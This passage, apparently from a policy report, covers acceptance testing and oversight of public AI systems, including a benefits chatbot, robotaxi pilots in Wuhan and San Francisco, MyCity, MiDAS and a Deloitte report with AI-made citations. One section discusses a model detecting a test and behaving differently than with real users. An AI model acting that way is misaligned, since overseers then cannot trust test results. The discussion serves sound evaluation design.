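Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

An agency that sees no harmful errors in 3,000 questions can conclude that the rate of such errors is probably below 1 in 1,000. To conclude that it is probably below 1 in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 questions without a harmful error.

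A test that allows no errors uses the fewest questions but often rejects good products. The table shows the options for a threshold of 1 error in 1,000 questions, and how often each would pass a chatbot that makes a third as many errors as the threshold allows.

| Harmful errors allowed | Questions needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 53% |
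| 5 | 10,600 | 85% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 97% |

With the shortest test, a vendor selling this good chatbot would fail almost two times in three. Some vendors would raise their price to cover that risk, and others would not bid. Allowing five errors costs the agency more but is much fairer to the vendor, and it protects the agency equally well against a chatbot that just misses the threshold.

Smaller tests can make a chatbot look safer than it is. The test suggested for New York's MyCity chatbot has 500 questions and allows five errors, so a chatbot with a true error rate of about 1 in 50 could pass. MyCity might well have failed, since reporters easily got wrong answers from it, but passing the test would not show that a chatbot was safe enough to advise thousands of people on their income.

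The larger test is affordable but not cheap. If a caseworker takes five minutes to grade a reply, grading 10,600 replies takes about 880 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs about $53,000, or roughly 5% of a $1 million contract. Repeating the test for four updates a year would make testing one of the larger costs of the service, so the agency would want the vendor to combine its changes into fewer releases.

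Agencies may find it harder to grade this test in time than to pay for it. Grading it would take about six full-time caseworkers within the 30 days envisaged in GSA's clause for a major new version, and about twelve within the 15 days for a minor one. Agencies with similar rules could share the work. They could also have another AI model grade the replies first, but they would need to check how many errors it missed. If the grading misses one harmful error in five, a measured rate of 1 in 1,000 means a true rate of 1 in 800.

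The calculation also depends on the questions being independent. An agency could reach 10,600 questions with less effort by writing 530 situations and asking about each in 20 different wordings, but a chatbot that misunderstands a rule may give the same wrong answer to all 20. In the worst case the agency has run only 530 independent trials, and even a perfect score would show only that the error rate is probably below about 1 in 177.

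### When the test no longer matches the service

A test result applies to questions like those in the test. Suppose 2% of questions concern disability reassessments, on which a chatbot makes a harmful error 1 time in 100. On everything else it makes one 1 time in 10,000. Its overall rate is about 1 in 3,400, so it will probably pass. Then the legislature changes the disability rules, and reassessments rise to 20% of all questions. The overall rate becomes about 1 in 480, more than twice the limit, even if the chatbot is no worse on any single topic. It probably would be worse, because its training data would describe the old rules.

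The public may also use the chatbot differently from how the agency tested it. People ask follow-up questions, paste in letters they don't understand, and forget to mention a partner's income until late in a conversation. A chatbot can answer 10,600 separate questions well and still fail to keep track of someone's circumstances over a ten-message conversation.

The agency can deal with much of this by grading a random sample of real conversations. If it graded 900 each month, it would have 10,800 after a year, slightly more than in the acceptance test. One month's sample would reveal only large problems, since finding no harmful errors in 900 conversations shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 300. The agency would need to sample at random rather than rely on complaints, because some people would never find out that the advice was wrong. Its staff would have to read some private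 conversations, so it should keep the grading in-house and tell users about it.

A test can also mislead if the model detects it and behaves differently. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize a laboratory emissions test and pollute less while it was running. A language model may do something similar without anyone intending it. It may detect unusually tidy wording or a long run of similar questions, and answer more cautiously than it would for a member of the public.

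The 3/n rule assumes that a failure is as likely in the test as in ordinary use. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, 30,000 perfect answers show only how it behaves on such prompts, and asking another 30,000 questions in the same way would not help. The agency has to make the test harder to distinguish from ordinary use, for example by keeping people's original spelling and mixing test questions in with live traffic. GSA's right to test the system as configured for its users helps, because a special test version might reveal the test to the model or work differently.

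For a benefits chatbot, the risk that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test is probably a smaller worry than changing questions. Suspecting a test doesn't give a model the right answer about a rule it hasn't learned, though it might lead the model to check its sources more carefully or express uncertainty more often. Suspicion matters more for properties that depend on restraint, such as whether an AI agent leaves confidential files alone when it could open them.

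Testing is also impractical for very rare disasters. An agency that wanted to show a failure rate below 1 in 10 million would need about 30 million trials without a failure. Limiting what the system can do works better. The benefits chatbot in the example has no access to the claims database, so no mistake it makes can cancel anyone's payments. An engineer can verify that restriction by inspecting the system's permissions and trying to get around them, and the agency can make the restriction a condition of acceptance.

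## Do driverless-car pilot zones find faults and act on them?

An agency can deny a chatbot access to its claims database, but a driverless taxi has to move among other people to be useful, and some of its faults will show up only in traffic. Pilot zones usually use Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions and don't need a human ready to take over.

Driverless taxis have failed seriously in Wuhan, Zhuzhou and San Francisco, and in each city the service stopped soon afterwards. The public found out in detail what had gone wrong only in San Francisco.

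### How a company gets onto the road in China

A company normally passes through four stages in a Chinese pilot zone. National rules from 2021 set minimum conditions for testing and for demonstrations with passengers, and cities have more freedom over the later stages.

| Stage | What the company may do | What it must show or provide |
|---|---|---|
| Road testing | Drive on approved public roads with a test driver in the car | Results from a closed track, at least 5 million yuan (about $730,000) of accident cover per car, and live data on position, speed and driving mode |
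| Demonstration | Carry passengers or goods, with a safety driver | At least 240 hours or 1,000 km of automated driving in the same area, with no traffic offence and no crash for which the car was to blame |
| Driverless operation | Take the safety driver out | The city's approval, a good record at the earlier stages and staff who can help remotely |
| Paid service | Charge fares | The city's approval and, under national guidelines from 2023, at least one remote worker for every three driverless taxis |

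Cities sometimes change the order of the stages. In 2021, Beijing let the search company Baidu and the start-up Pony.ai charge fares while safety drivers were still on board. At every stage, the car must keep a record of at least the 90 seconds before a crash, and the company has 24 hours to report a crash that kills or seriously injures someone.

A zone can be as small as a list of streets. 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *关于指定开放智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点路段的通告* (2024), a notice from the city of Chongqing, opened ten city roads totalling 36.57 km and seven expressways totalling 88.94 km to a national pilot. With such a list, officials can keep a new system off roads it is not ready for, and they know which roads to check when something goes wrong.

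The coastal city of Shantou also involves a third party, which ranks below a committee of city departments and the pilot district, according to 汕头市工业和信息化局's *关于市政协十四届五次会议第20260135号提案的答复* (2026), a reply from the city's industry bureau to a local political adviser. The city requires the same 5 million yuan of insurance for each driverless delivery or cleaning vehicle. A third party could reduce the conflict of interest in a city that both promotes a trial and judges it, provided the company being tested does not choose or pay that third party.

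The mileage condition screens out only cars that can barely drive. By the three-over-n rule used for the benefits chatbot, 1,000 km without a crash is compatible with an average of one crash about every 330 km. Insurance helps victims more than it helps an official decide whether a car is safe, although a company whose cars crash often may face higher premiums.

These conditions mostly concern one car at a time. The national rules require a risk analysis and an emergency plan, but a company does not have to cut the data link to its whole fleet and show officials what happens.

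### Early warnings in Wuhan

Wuhan wanted to lead the driverless-car industry. *武汉加速跃向全球“自动驾驶”第一城* (黄, 刘 and 张, 2024), a provincial newspaper article, reported that the city was the first in China to publish a policy for paid service without a driver. By the end of 2023 it had opened about 3,380 km of road to testing, across some 3,000 square kilometres. By March 2024 nearly 570 driverless taxis and buses were running there regularly.

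Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, started charging for driverless rides in Wuhan in August 2022. Three years later Baidu announced that its cars there were breaking even, meaning each car's fares covered its direct running costs, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Both the city and the company had strong reasons to want Wuhan to be seen as a success.

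Residents noticed faults well before the 2026 outage. In July 2024, 钛媒体, a technology news outlet, counted 324 posts about Apollo Go on the city's public message board. People described cars that sat still at green lights, drove into the middle of a junction on red, or froze halfway through a turn. The authority running one of the zones replied that the car in question was a test vehicle still being adjusted, and that traffic police would talk regularly with the company.

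The posts described specific behaviour at specific places, which officials could have checked against the cars' data. The number of posts is poor evidence on its own, because taxi drivers feared for their jobs and some of the people complaining may have just wanted the cars gone. The reply set no deadline for a fix and no limit on how often a car could block a junction. No public evidence connects the stalls of 2024 with the outage of 2026, so we can't assume that fixing the stalls would have prevented the outage.

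Starting in late 2024, regulators stopped issuing permits for several months, but mainly to calm public anger about jobs, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Approvals resumed in early 2025. *Policy Cooling Period Ends as Robotaxis Set for Public Testing* (Zhai, 2025) reported that Wuhan's new ordinance on promoting connected vehicles took effect that March.

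### The night of March 31, 2026

Wuhan police started getting calls at 8:57 p.m. about Apollo Go cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said that at least 100 cars had stopped. Police blamed a suspected system failure and reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary cars.

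In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang describes one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. He called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The trip should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

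Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up each time, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). That passenger called the helpline more than 20 times before anyone answered. A different passenger reached an agent within seconds and got out safely, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a republished newspaper article.

The cars may have done what their designers intended. A Level 4 car that meets a problem it cannot handle is supposed to enter a "minimal risk condition", which can mean stopping. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once suggested a broken link between the cars and Baidu's central system more than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives the same explanation as fact but names no source. The explanation fits the "network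 issue" message and is probably right, but it is still an inference.

Stopping is sensible for a single car that runs into trouble on a quiet street, but 100 cars stopping on busy roads create a new hazard, and the company has to rescue all of them. If ten crews go out and each needs 20 minutes per car, including travel, the last passenger waits three hours and 20 minutes. The guideline of one remote worker for every three cars would not help if the remote workers' own link to the cars had failed.

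Baidu's mileage could not reveal this problem. By spring 2026 Apollo Go had driven more than 330 million km, over 220 million of them without a driver (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). That is useful evidence of how often a single car hits something, but all the cars depend on the same central system, so a thousand cars driving for a day test that system for only one day. Apollo Go had run driverless service in Wuhan for about 1,300 days. Even with no outage in that time, the three-over-n rule would still have allowed for a rate as high as one outage about every 430 days.

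Officials and companies in China also had three months' warning from abroad that a whole fleet could stop at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the road.

### An investigation without published findings

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on April 1 that it had stopped taking orders across Wuhan. The next day, an official at the city's transport bureau said that an investigation had begun and that the city would publish its findings and the corrections it required.

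金融科技日报 reported that it had not done so by early September. By late November, neither the city nor Baidu appeared to have published an explanation. A 虎嗅网 article on November 27 described months of corrective work but gave no cause.

The investigation may well have been thorough, and officials may have found the fault, made Baidu fix it and tested the result. But engineers at other companies cannot check their own systems for a fault that nobody has described. Officials in the other cities that host Apollo Go cannot check for it either, unless Wuhan or Baidu has told them about it privately.

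When Apollo Go's cars reappeared in Guangdong province, they had new paint and a card showing passengers where to find the emergency door release and the safety hammer, according to 王. The card could help a passenger stuck on an elevated road get out, but neither of these visible changes addresses why the cars stopped.

In August Apollo Go also updated the risk notice that passengers accept when they order a car. 金融科技日报 reported that the notice lists network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks, and treats ordering a ride as agreeing to bear them. The notice describes the technology as still being tested. It is frank about the risks, but other road users, such as a driver who runs into the back of a stalled robotaxi, have not agreed to bear them.

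Baidu meanwhile described its safety record as excellent in its third-quarter results (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026). At an international summit in November, its chief executive, Robin Li, said the record was about ten times better than that of human drivers (Gasgoo, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*, 2026). That could be true of injuries per kilometre, but outsiders cannot check it without the crash data. An injury rate would also not count an outage that traps passengers but injures nobody.

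### The freeze on permits

In April the industry ministry and two other agencies called in officials from cities with driverless-car pilots and told local governments to review their programmes and monitor safety more closely. Bloomberg's sources said that regulators had also stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, so companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or move into new cities.

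Yet Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported on May 28 that Pony.ai and its rival WeRide had added hundreds of cars to their fleets that year. According to Caixin's AI-generated summary of the article, Pony.ai had more than 1,700 cars by May 24, about 250 more than two months earlier. WeRide had about 1,000 in China by the end of April, up about 200 since late March.

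Some of those cars must have joined before the freeze, which seems to have begun around mid-April. But if Pony.ai added its cars at a steady rate, about 160 of the 250 came after that. Neither report explains this conclusively, but the most likely explanation is that the freeze applied to new permits, and companies kept putting cars on the road under permits they already had. The companies may also count cars they have received that cannot yet carry passengers.

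The freeze therefore seems to have slowed the industry without stopping it. According to 虎嗅网, Caixin has also reported that several companies expanded more slowly during the review. Pony.ai told Bloomberg in April that its existing services were running normally and its preparations for two more cities were on schedule.

A freeze on every company is a blunt response to one company's failure. Pony.ai's and WeRide's cars had not stalled in Wuhan, but both companies' shares fell by about 2% on the day of the news, while Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9%. WeRide's chief executive argued for targeted safety rules, like those in aviation, instead of blanket restrictions. His argument is reasonable, though a short general pause made sense while nobody outside Baidu knew whether other fleets had the same weakness. Once investigators knew the cause, publishing it would have let regulators restrict only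 the companies whose fleets had that weakness.

Regulators finished the industry-wide review in late June and resumed issuing permits city by city, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, another Bloomberg report. One of the first permits went to the driving-software company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, which had amended its rules to make entry easier and explore opening the whole city to robotaxis. Cities compete for these companies, so a city that asks for more evidence than its neighbours may lose a trial to one of them.

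### A partial return

Apollo Go came back sooner in some cities than in Wuhan. In late June it was running normally in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing, Hefei or several other cities where the app still listed the service as open. In Wuhan, people photographed its cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers inside.

By August 3, passengers could order cars in three Wuhan districts, all away from the busiest central streets. Users in the city's economic development zone completed trips, while others in the suburban district of Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

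In November, however, local officials told a resident that Apollo Go was testing on roads in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. This is hard to reconcile with the rides in August. Those passengers may have been in a limited trial that the city does not count as commercial, or the service may have shrunk again. Either way, Apollo Go had not returned to full service in Wuhan almost eight months after the outage.

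Letting driverless cars return in stages is a good way to use a pilot zone, because the city can start on easier roads, put safety drivers back in the cars and widen the area as results come in. It would be even better if the public knew what results the city was waiting for.

### Collisions in Zhuzhou

Hello, a Chinese company best known for shared bicycles, began a robotaxi trial in the city of Zhuzhou in August 2025. In November one of its cars had a collision and did not stop immediately. In December one dragged a pedestrian underneath it. Hello's service was then suspended, and a worker on the city's information line could not say when it would resume, according to 金融科技日报.

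The November collision was a serious warning, because a car that drives on after hitting something may not have detected what it hit. Officials could have put safety drivers back or restricted the cars' speed until Hello had explained the collision. The service kept running until a later collision left someone under a car. It is unclear from the reports whether anyone took either precaution after the November collision, or whether the two collisions had a common cause.

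Minor incidents are hard to act on because a city that halted a trial after every bump would struggle to finish one. The city therefore needs to decide beforehand which incidents are serious enough to halt a trial. A vehicle failing to stop after a collision would be an obvious choice, even if nobody was hurt.

### What Cruise showed California

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

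Zhu thought the Wuhan cars should have pulled over. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but not when a person is under the car. A general instruction to "reach a safe state" is therefore too vague to be a safety property. Someone has to work out which state is safe after each kind of failure, and test each case separately.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video but never pointed out the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing the video properly.

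On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a collision.

In August, the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after several crashes, including one with a fire engine, and Cruise had agreed. The city's fire department had recorded dozens of occasions when driverless cars got in its way, but San Francisco could not withdraw a permit. Also in August, another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, had approved round-the-clock paid service over the city's objections.

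San Francisco had little to gain from promoting Cruise and complained loudly, but it had no power to stop the cars. Wuhan had much more power over Apollo Go, but it also had a strong interest in the trial's success. The best arrangement would probably let the host city trigger a review by a regulator that has not promoted the service.

Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in penalties to the Public Utilities Commission, the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA and the Justice Department for leaving information out of its reports. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the fines mattered far less to it than the permits did. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to compete. The suspension was a major reason, but General Motors might have given up on such an expensive business anyway.

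### Crash reporting in the United States

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The order was useful in Cruise's case because the company had to report to the federal government as well as the state, which made it harder to give an incomplete account to both.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they need not report a minor crash involving a driverless car if it caused less than $1,000 of property damage. The higher threshold reduces paperwork about trivial damage. The longer deadline is harder to defend when an entire fleet may share the fault that caused a crash. If 1,000 cars each made 20 trips a day, the peak rate for Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan, they would make 80,000 more trips in the extra four days.

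A crash-reporting rule also does not cover failures that are not crashes. If the Wuhan failure had happened in the United States, the company might have had to report the rear-end collisions, but not most of the 100 stationary cars. In 2025 California's DMV proposed that companies also report cars that become immobilized on the road, which would cover much of this gap.

NHTSA publishes crash reports as a spreadsheet, but companies can ask it to withhold their written account of what happened. Tesla did this for its first robotaxi crashes in Texas in 2025, so readers could see that a car had hit something but not how. California publishes the companies' individual crash reports.

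Outsiders in China have much less information. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists the Wuhan outage based on three reports and an alleged collision with a pedestrian based on one. The database is an independent collection of reported AI failures, so it can include only what journalists and residents notice.

| | Chinese pilot city | California | US federal regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
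| Who reports a crash | The company, to local authorities | The company, to the DMV within ten days | The company, to NHTSA, within five days if the crash is serious |
| What the public can see | Police notices, company statements and press reports | Individual crash reports | A spreadsheet of crashes, sometimes without the company's account |
| Who can stop the service | The city, while ministries can hold up new permits nationwide | The DMV, or the Public Utilities Commission for passenger service | NHTSA can order a recall but cannot withdraw a state permit |

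In all three systems the company writes the report, so a regulator needs some way to check it. The DMV could check with another agency. Chinese cities receive live data from the cars, which is in principle a better check, because they could see 100 cars stop without waiting for anyone to call.

### Licences and access, not purchases

Passengers paid for these services and the authorities hosted and licensed them, so none stopped because a government withheld payment. California withdrew Cruise's permits. Apollo Go lost commercial access to Wuhan's roads while national regulators held up permits for the whole industry. Reports do not make clear whether Hello or the city decided to suspend the service in Zhuzhou, but Hello was also operating there with the city's permission.

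The lost fares were trivial for Baidu. A 10 km trip cost between 4 and 16 yuan, according to 王. Even if all 1,000 cars had made 20 trips a day at the highest price, four months without service would have cost Baidu less than 40 million yuan, compared with revenue of 30.8 billion yuan in the third quarter alone. A public buyer spending 40 million yuan on rides over four months would have had very little influence over the company.

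Baidu had much more to lose in future business. It could not expand while permits were frozen, and it had lost the city it used to show investors that robotaxis could cover their costs. A host city therefore has the most leverage while the company still needs permission to grow. Once a service runs in dozens of cities, each city will probably find it harder to get a fault fixed by threatening to close its roads.

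Suspension also leaves residents paying more for rides, which makes it harder for a city to maintain. Ordinary taxis charge 18 to 30 yuan for the same trip, and by June people in Wuhan were asking online when the cheaper cars would return. Others liked the emptier roads. A city can answer both groups if it has set out what the company must fix.

### From pilots to general rules

A pilot condition protects people only inside the zone. China is now drafting two sets of rules that would apply to automated cars generally.

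The industry ministry published a draft national standard for automated driving systems in February 2026, and officials finished a version for final approval on June 16. The June version allows companies to help their cars remotely, but the cars must not depend on that help to drive. If the connection becomes unstable or remote help fails, the car must control itself, for example by making a safe stop. According to 王, companies would also have to document how their systems handle faults and support this with verifiable evidence.

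The first draft of the standard came out before the Wuhan outage, so the outage cannot have been the reason for it, though the standard reads like a response and some Chinese commentators treat it as one. The outage may have made the officials who finished the text pay more attention to lost connections. Earlier stalls in pilot zones could also have influenced them, but the coverage of the drafts offers no direct evidence that they did.

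The value of requiring a safe stop depends heavily on how the term is defined. If the outage did begin with a lost connection, the Wuhan cars arguably stopped safely, since they halted without hitting anyone. A more useful requirement would specify where cars must stop and how soon, such as at the roadside within two minutes in 95% of trials when there is room. Testers would also need to cut the connection to many cars at once, because a test with a single car would never overload the helpline.

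The other draft would amend the road traffic law. Legislators first reviewed it on August 25, 2026. An automated car would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before it could be registered. If it broke a rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be held responsible, and a company that blamed something other than the automated driving would have to prove it, according to 金融科技日报. California made a smaller change. Since July 2026, a 2024 law has let police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

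It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company because it has most of the evidence. A pedestrian cannot inspect a car's software, and even the police may struggle to interpret its records. It is less clear who would be responsible for an outage like Wuhan's, where the cars might work properly and the fault might lie in a network run by someone other than the manufacturer. Investigators could see from the 90 seconds of data in each car's recorder that the car had lost contact, but they would need the central system's records to find out why.

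Press coverage of the two drafts mentions no duty to publish what investigators find. A city can impose one without waiting for national law, by requiring the company to publish the cause of the failure and evidence of the fix before a suspended service carries passengers again. Wuhan had the chance to ask for this before Apollo Go's cars returned in the summer.

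## What failed public AI systems show about their contracts

A city finds out the same evening when 100 driverless taxis stop on busy roads, but a public office can give out wrong answers or false accusations for months before anyone in charge notices. Audits, court rulings and released letters show how this happened with New York's MyCity chatbot, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, and a consultant's report to the Australian government that contained AI errors. New York also tested weapon scanners in its subway and published some of the results. The buyers' contracts played a different part in each case.

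### New York's chatbot

The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, a website meant to bring New York City's services together. By October 2025 the city's technology office had spent more than $100 million on the site through more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors, according to the city comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

The clearest contract failure was in the planning. The office paid one vendor, Innovative Business Concepts, $2.5 million under four contracts that called for a roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates. The auditors asked for these documents for months, but the office could not show that the vendor had delivered them. Officials replied that they used an "agile" method, adjusting the plan as they went, and had never expected a final plan. Many good software teams work this way, but these contracts listed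 the documents, and the office's amendments to two of the contracts added work without removing any.

The city also required new online services to pass a speed test before launch. Pages had to respond in under three seconds on average, and nine out of ten had to respond in under five. Officials said they tested every release, but they gave the auditors no proof that the releases passed. In recent tests that they did share, the slowest tenth of the chatbot's answers about city services took at least 12 to 16 seconds, depending on the question, but the chatbot stayed online.

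The city had set an exact limit on response time, although a slow answer does little harm. For accuracy, the auditors could cite only a general federal framework under which AI systems should be reliable and consistent. It is unclear whether any vendor had promised the city a specific level of accuracy.

The technology office and the New York City Comptroller had no agreed measure of accuracy, so they could not settle how often the chatbot was right. The office put its accuracy above 95%. The Comptroller found that the office had left some questions out of the total, and that counting all of them gave weekly rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. They also disagreed about users' feedback. In July and August 2025, the chatbot received more than 2,200 questions and 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of which were thumbs down. The Comptroller's auditors reported this as 71% negative feedback,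 while the office divided by all the questions and got about 2%.

Neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate, because annoyed users are probably more likely to click and some people never learn that an answer was wrong. Grading a random sample of answers, as suggested for the benefits chatbot, would have given a better estimate.

Some faults were easy to find by rewording the same question. The chatbot gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". People who write English as a second language presumably ran into this more often.

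After journalists exposed the more serious errors in 2024, the city told users to "always double-check" the chatbot's information, The Markup reported. This left business owners to do the checking that the city had not done. By late 2025 the technology office had no plans to move the chatbot out of "beta testing", so it could have stayed there indefinitely without ever having to pass. The new mayor ended it more than two years after launch, partly to save money. According to The Markup, he cited its cost of about half a million dollars.

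### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan had good reasons to want better fraud detection. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The agency worked with private contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It spent $60.8 million on the system, according to McClallen's article on a later state audit.

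MiDAS began handling claims in October 2013. It compared records, sent a questionnaire to anyone whose claim looked suspicious, and then used fixed rules to decide whether the person had committed fraud. It found people guilty if they did not return the questionnaire or if they ticked certain multiple-choice answers, according to a 2023 appeal ruling, FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system could then start collecting the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. MiDAS falsely accused thousands of people, and the penalties drove some into bankruptcy, according to Detroit Free Press' *Judge* (2021).

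People fail to answer letters for many innocent reasons, such as having moved or found a job. A program that treats silence as fraud will accuse honest people even if it has no bugs. The agency's own staff had written the questionnaires and notices, and the agency wanted to automate as many decisions as it could. Much of the fault lay in what the agency asked for, so a contract requiring the vendors to build it on time and within budget would not have prevented the harm.

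A test on old cases probably would have revealed that MiDAS treated an unreturned form as fraud. Suppose the agency had tested it on 1,000 claims that experienced staff had already judged honest, and 200 of those claimants had not returned a form. MiDAS would have flagged all 200 as frauds, and the agency would have known this before accusing anyone. The appeals court's history of the project mentions no such test.

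Warning signs appeared in the appeals system. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, and that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases. Losing that often gave the agency reason to examine how it made decisions, but neither figure measures how often MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong. The 21% excludes fraud cases, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

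In August 2015, 22 months after launch, the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions. The US Department of Labor and Michigan's auditor general later questioned whether such decisions were legal, whether the rules made sense, and whether claimants could understand the notices.

The claimants had to seek their own remedy in court, suing state officials and two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said the contractors had "played key roles" in developing the system. In 2021 a judge allowed the case against the companies to go ahead. Two years later the appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that procedures like these were unlawful. The claims against the companies were still pending eight years after the agency had switched off the feature.

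Michigan still has trouble supervising its vendors. The state's Office of the Auditor General reported "insufficient oversight of vendor performance for IT contracts" in *IT Contracting* (April 2026).

### The subway scanners

In summer 2024, New York police tested Evolv's AI weapon scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. They scanned 2,749 people and got 118 false alarms, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, according to *AI Weapon Scanners in NYC Subway Yield False Positives* (2024), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

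The city had no contract with Evolv to enforce or terminate, so it could simply stop using the scanners. The main burden fell on riders whom police searched for no reason and on the officers who ran the scanners.

Police reported a false-alarm rate of 4.29% of everyone scanned. A rider who has been stopped might care more about the share of alarms that are false. If each knife set off one alarm, that share was 118 of 130, or 91%. Both figures are correct, but they lead to different decisions. Even the 4.29% rate would produce about 4,300 false alarms a day if 100,000 riders were scanned daily. The city also had an earlier warning from a pilot at Jacobi Hospital, where amNewYork reported a false-positive rate of 85% for guns, probably as a share of alarms.

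The published results do not show how many weapons the scanners missed, because nobody knows how many armed riders walked through. Police could have estimated the miss rate by having plainclothes officers carry unloaded guns through the scanners. If the scanners had missed none in 300 passes, the miss rate would probably have been below 1%, by the three-over-n rule.

Mayor Eric Adams called the scanners a "Sputnik moment" before the pilot. In late August, after it ended but before the public had seen any results, he called the pilot "very impressive", according to ArcaMax. The police published four sentences of results in October. City Hall said that the pilot had helped deter criminals, that the police were still evaluating it, and that they had signed no contract. If the city set a limit on false alarms beforehand, that limit has not come to light. The mayor could therefore call the pilot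 a success while his critics used the same numbers to call it a failure.

### The Deloitte refund

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the code that automates penalties for welfare recipients followed the law. The contract, worth about A$440,000, was for advice rather than an AI product, but what Deloitte delivered included some AI output.

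The department approved Deloitte's proposal to use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the code and set out the risks. But Deloitte's staff then also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations, according to a letter from the firm released by the Australian Department of Finance. They reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

The final report, dated July 4, 2025, assessed whether an automated system was following the law. Some of its legal sources did not exist, including two books and a journal article, but the employment department accepted it without noticing. A welfare academic spotted the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the department on August 22.

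The contract did help the department get money back. According to letters released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the final payment depended on the report meeting professional quality standards. In September a senior official demanded repayment of that instalment, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the price. Deloitte refunded it, and its chief executive apologised for the firm's failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte (2025)). The firm corrected the report and stood by its findings.

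"Professional quality standards" is about as vague as the "trusted" information New York promised. It was enough here because citing a book that doesn't exist falls below any professional standard, so nobody had to argue about a numerical threshold. The department would have found it much harder to recover money for a subtle mistake in the analysis of the code, even though such a mistake could have mattered more to welfare recipients.

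A short acceptance test might have caught the errors before the department paid. If one reference in ten is false, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one that is false. Checking all 20 takes a little over three hours at ten minutes each.

Another clause, requiring suppliers to report significant events, was less effective. Deloitte told the finance department that it did not think the errors had a material adverse impact under the relevant part of the agreement. By then the department had already learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a release from a party that was attacking the government over the affair. Deloitte also said that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. The employment department replied that nobody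 had told it AI was the cause, and asked the firm to correct the record.

Newer Australian templates for consultancy contracts let a department forbid AI or approve particular systems. If the department approves a system, the consultant must check its output and keep detailed records, according to an update from the Australian Department of Finance. The records would help an investigation. The other terms might not have changed much in Deloitte's case, because its staff had broken the firm's own policy on telling clients about AI and had checked the output.

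### Where the contracts fell short

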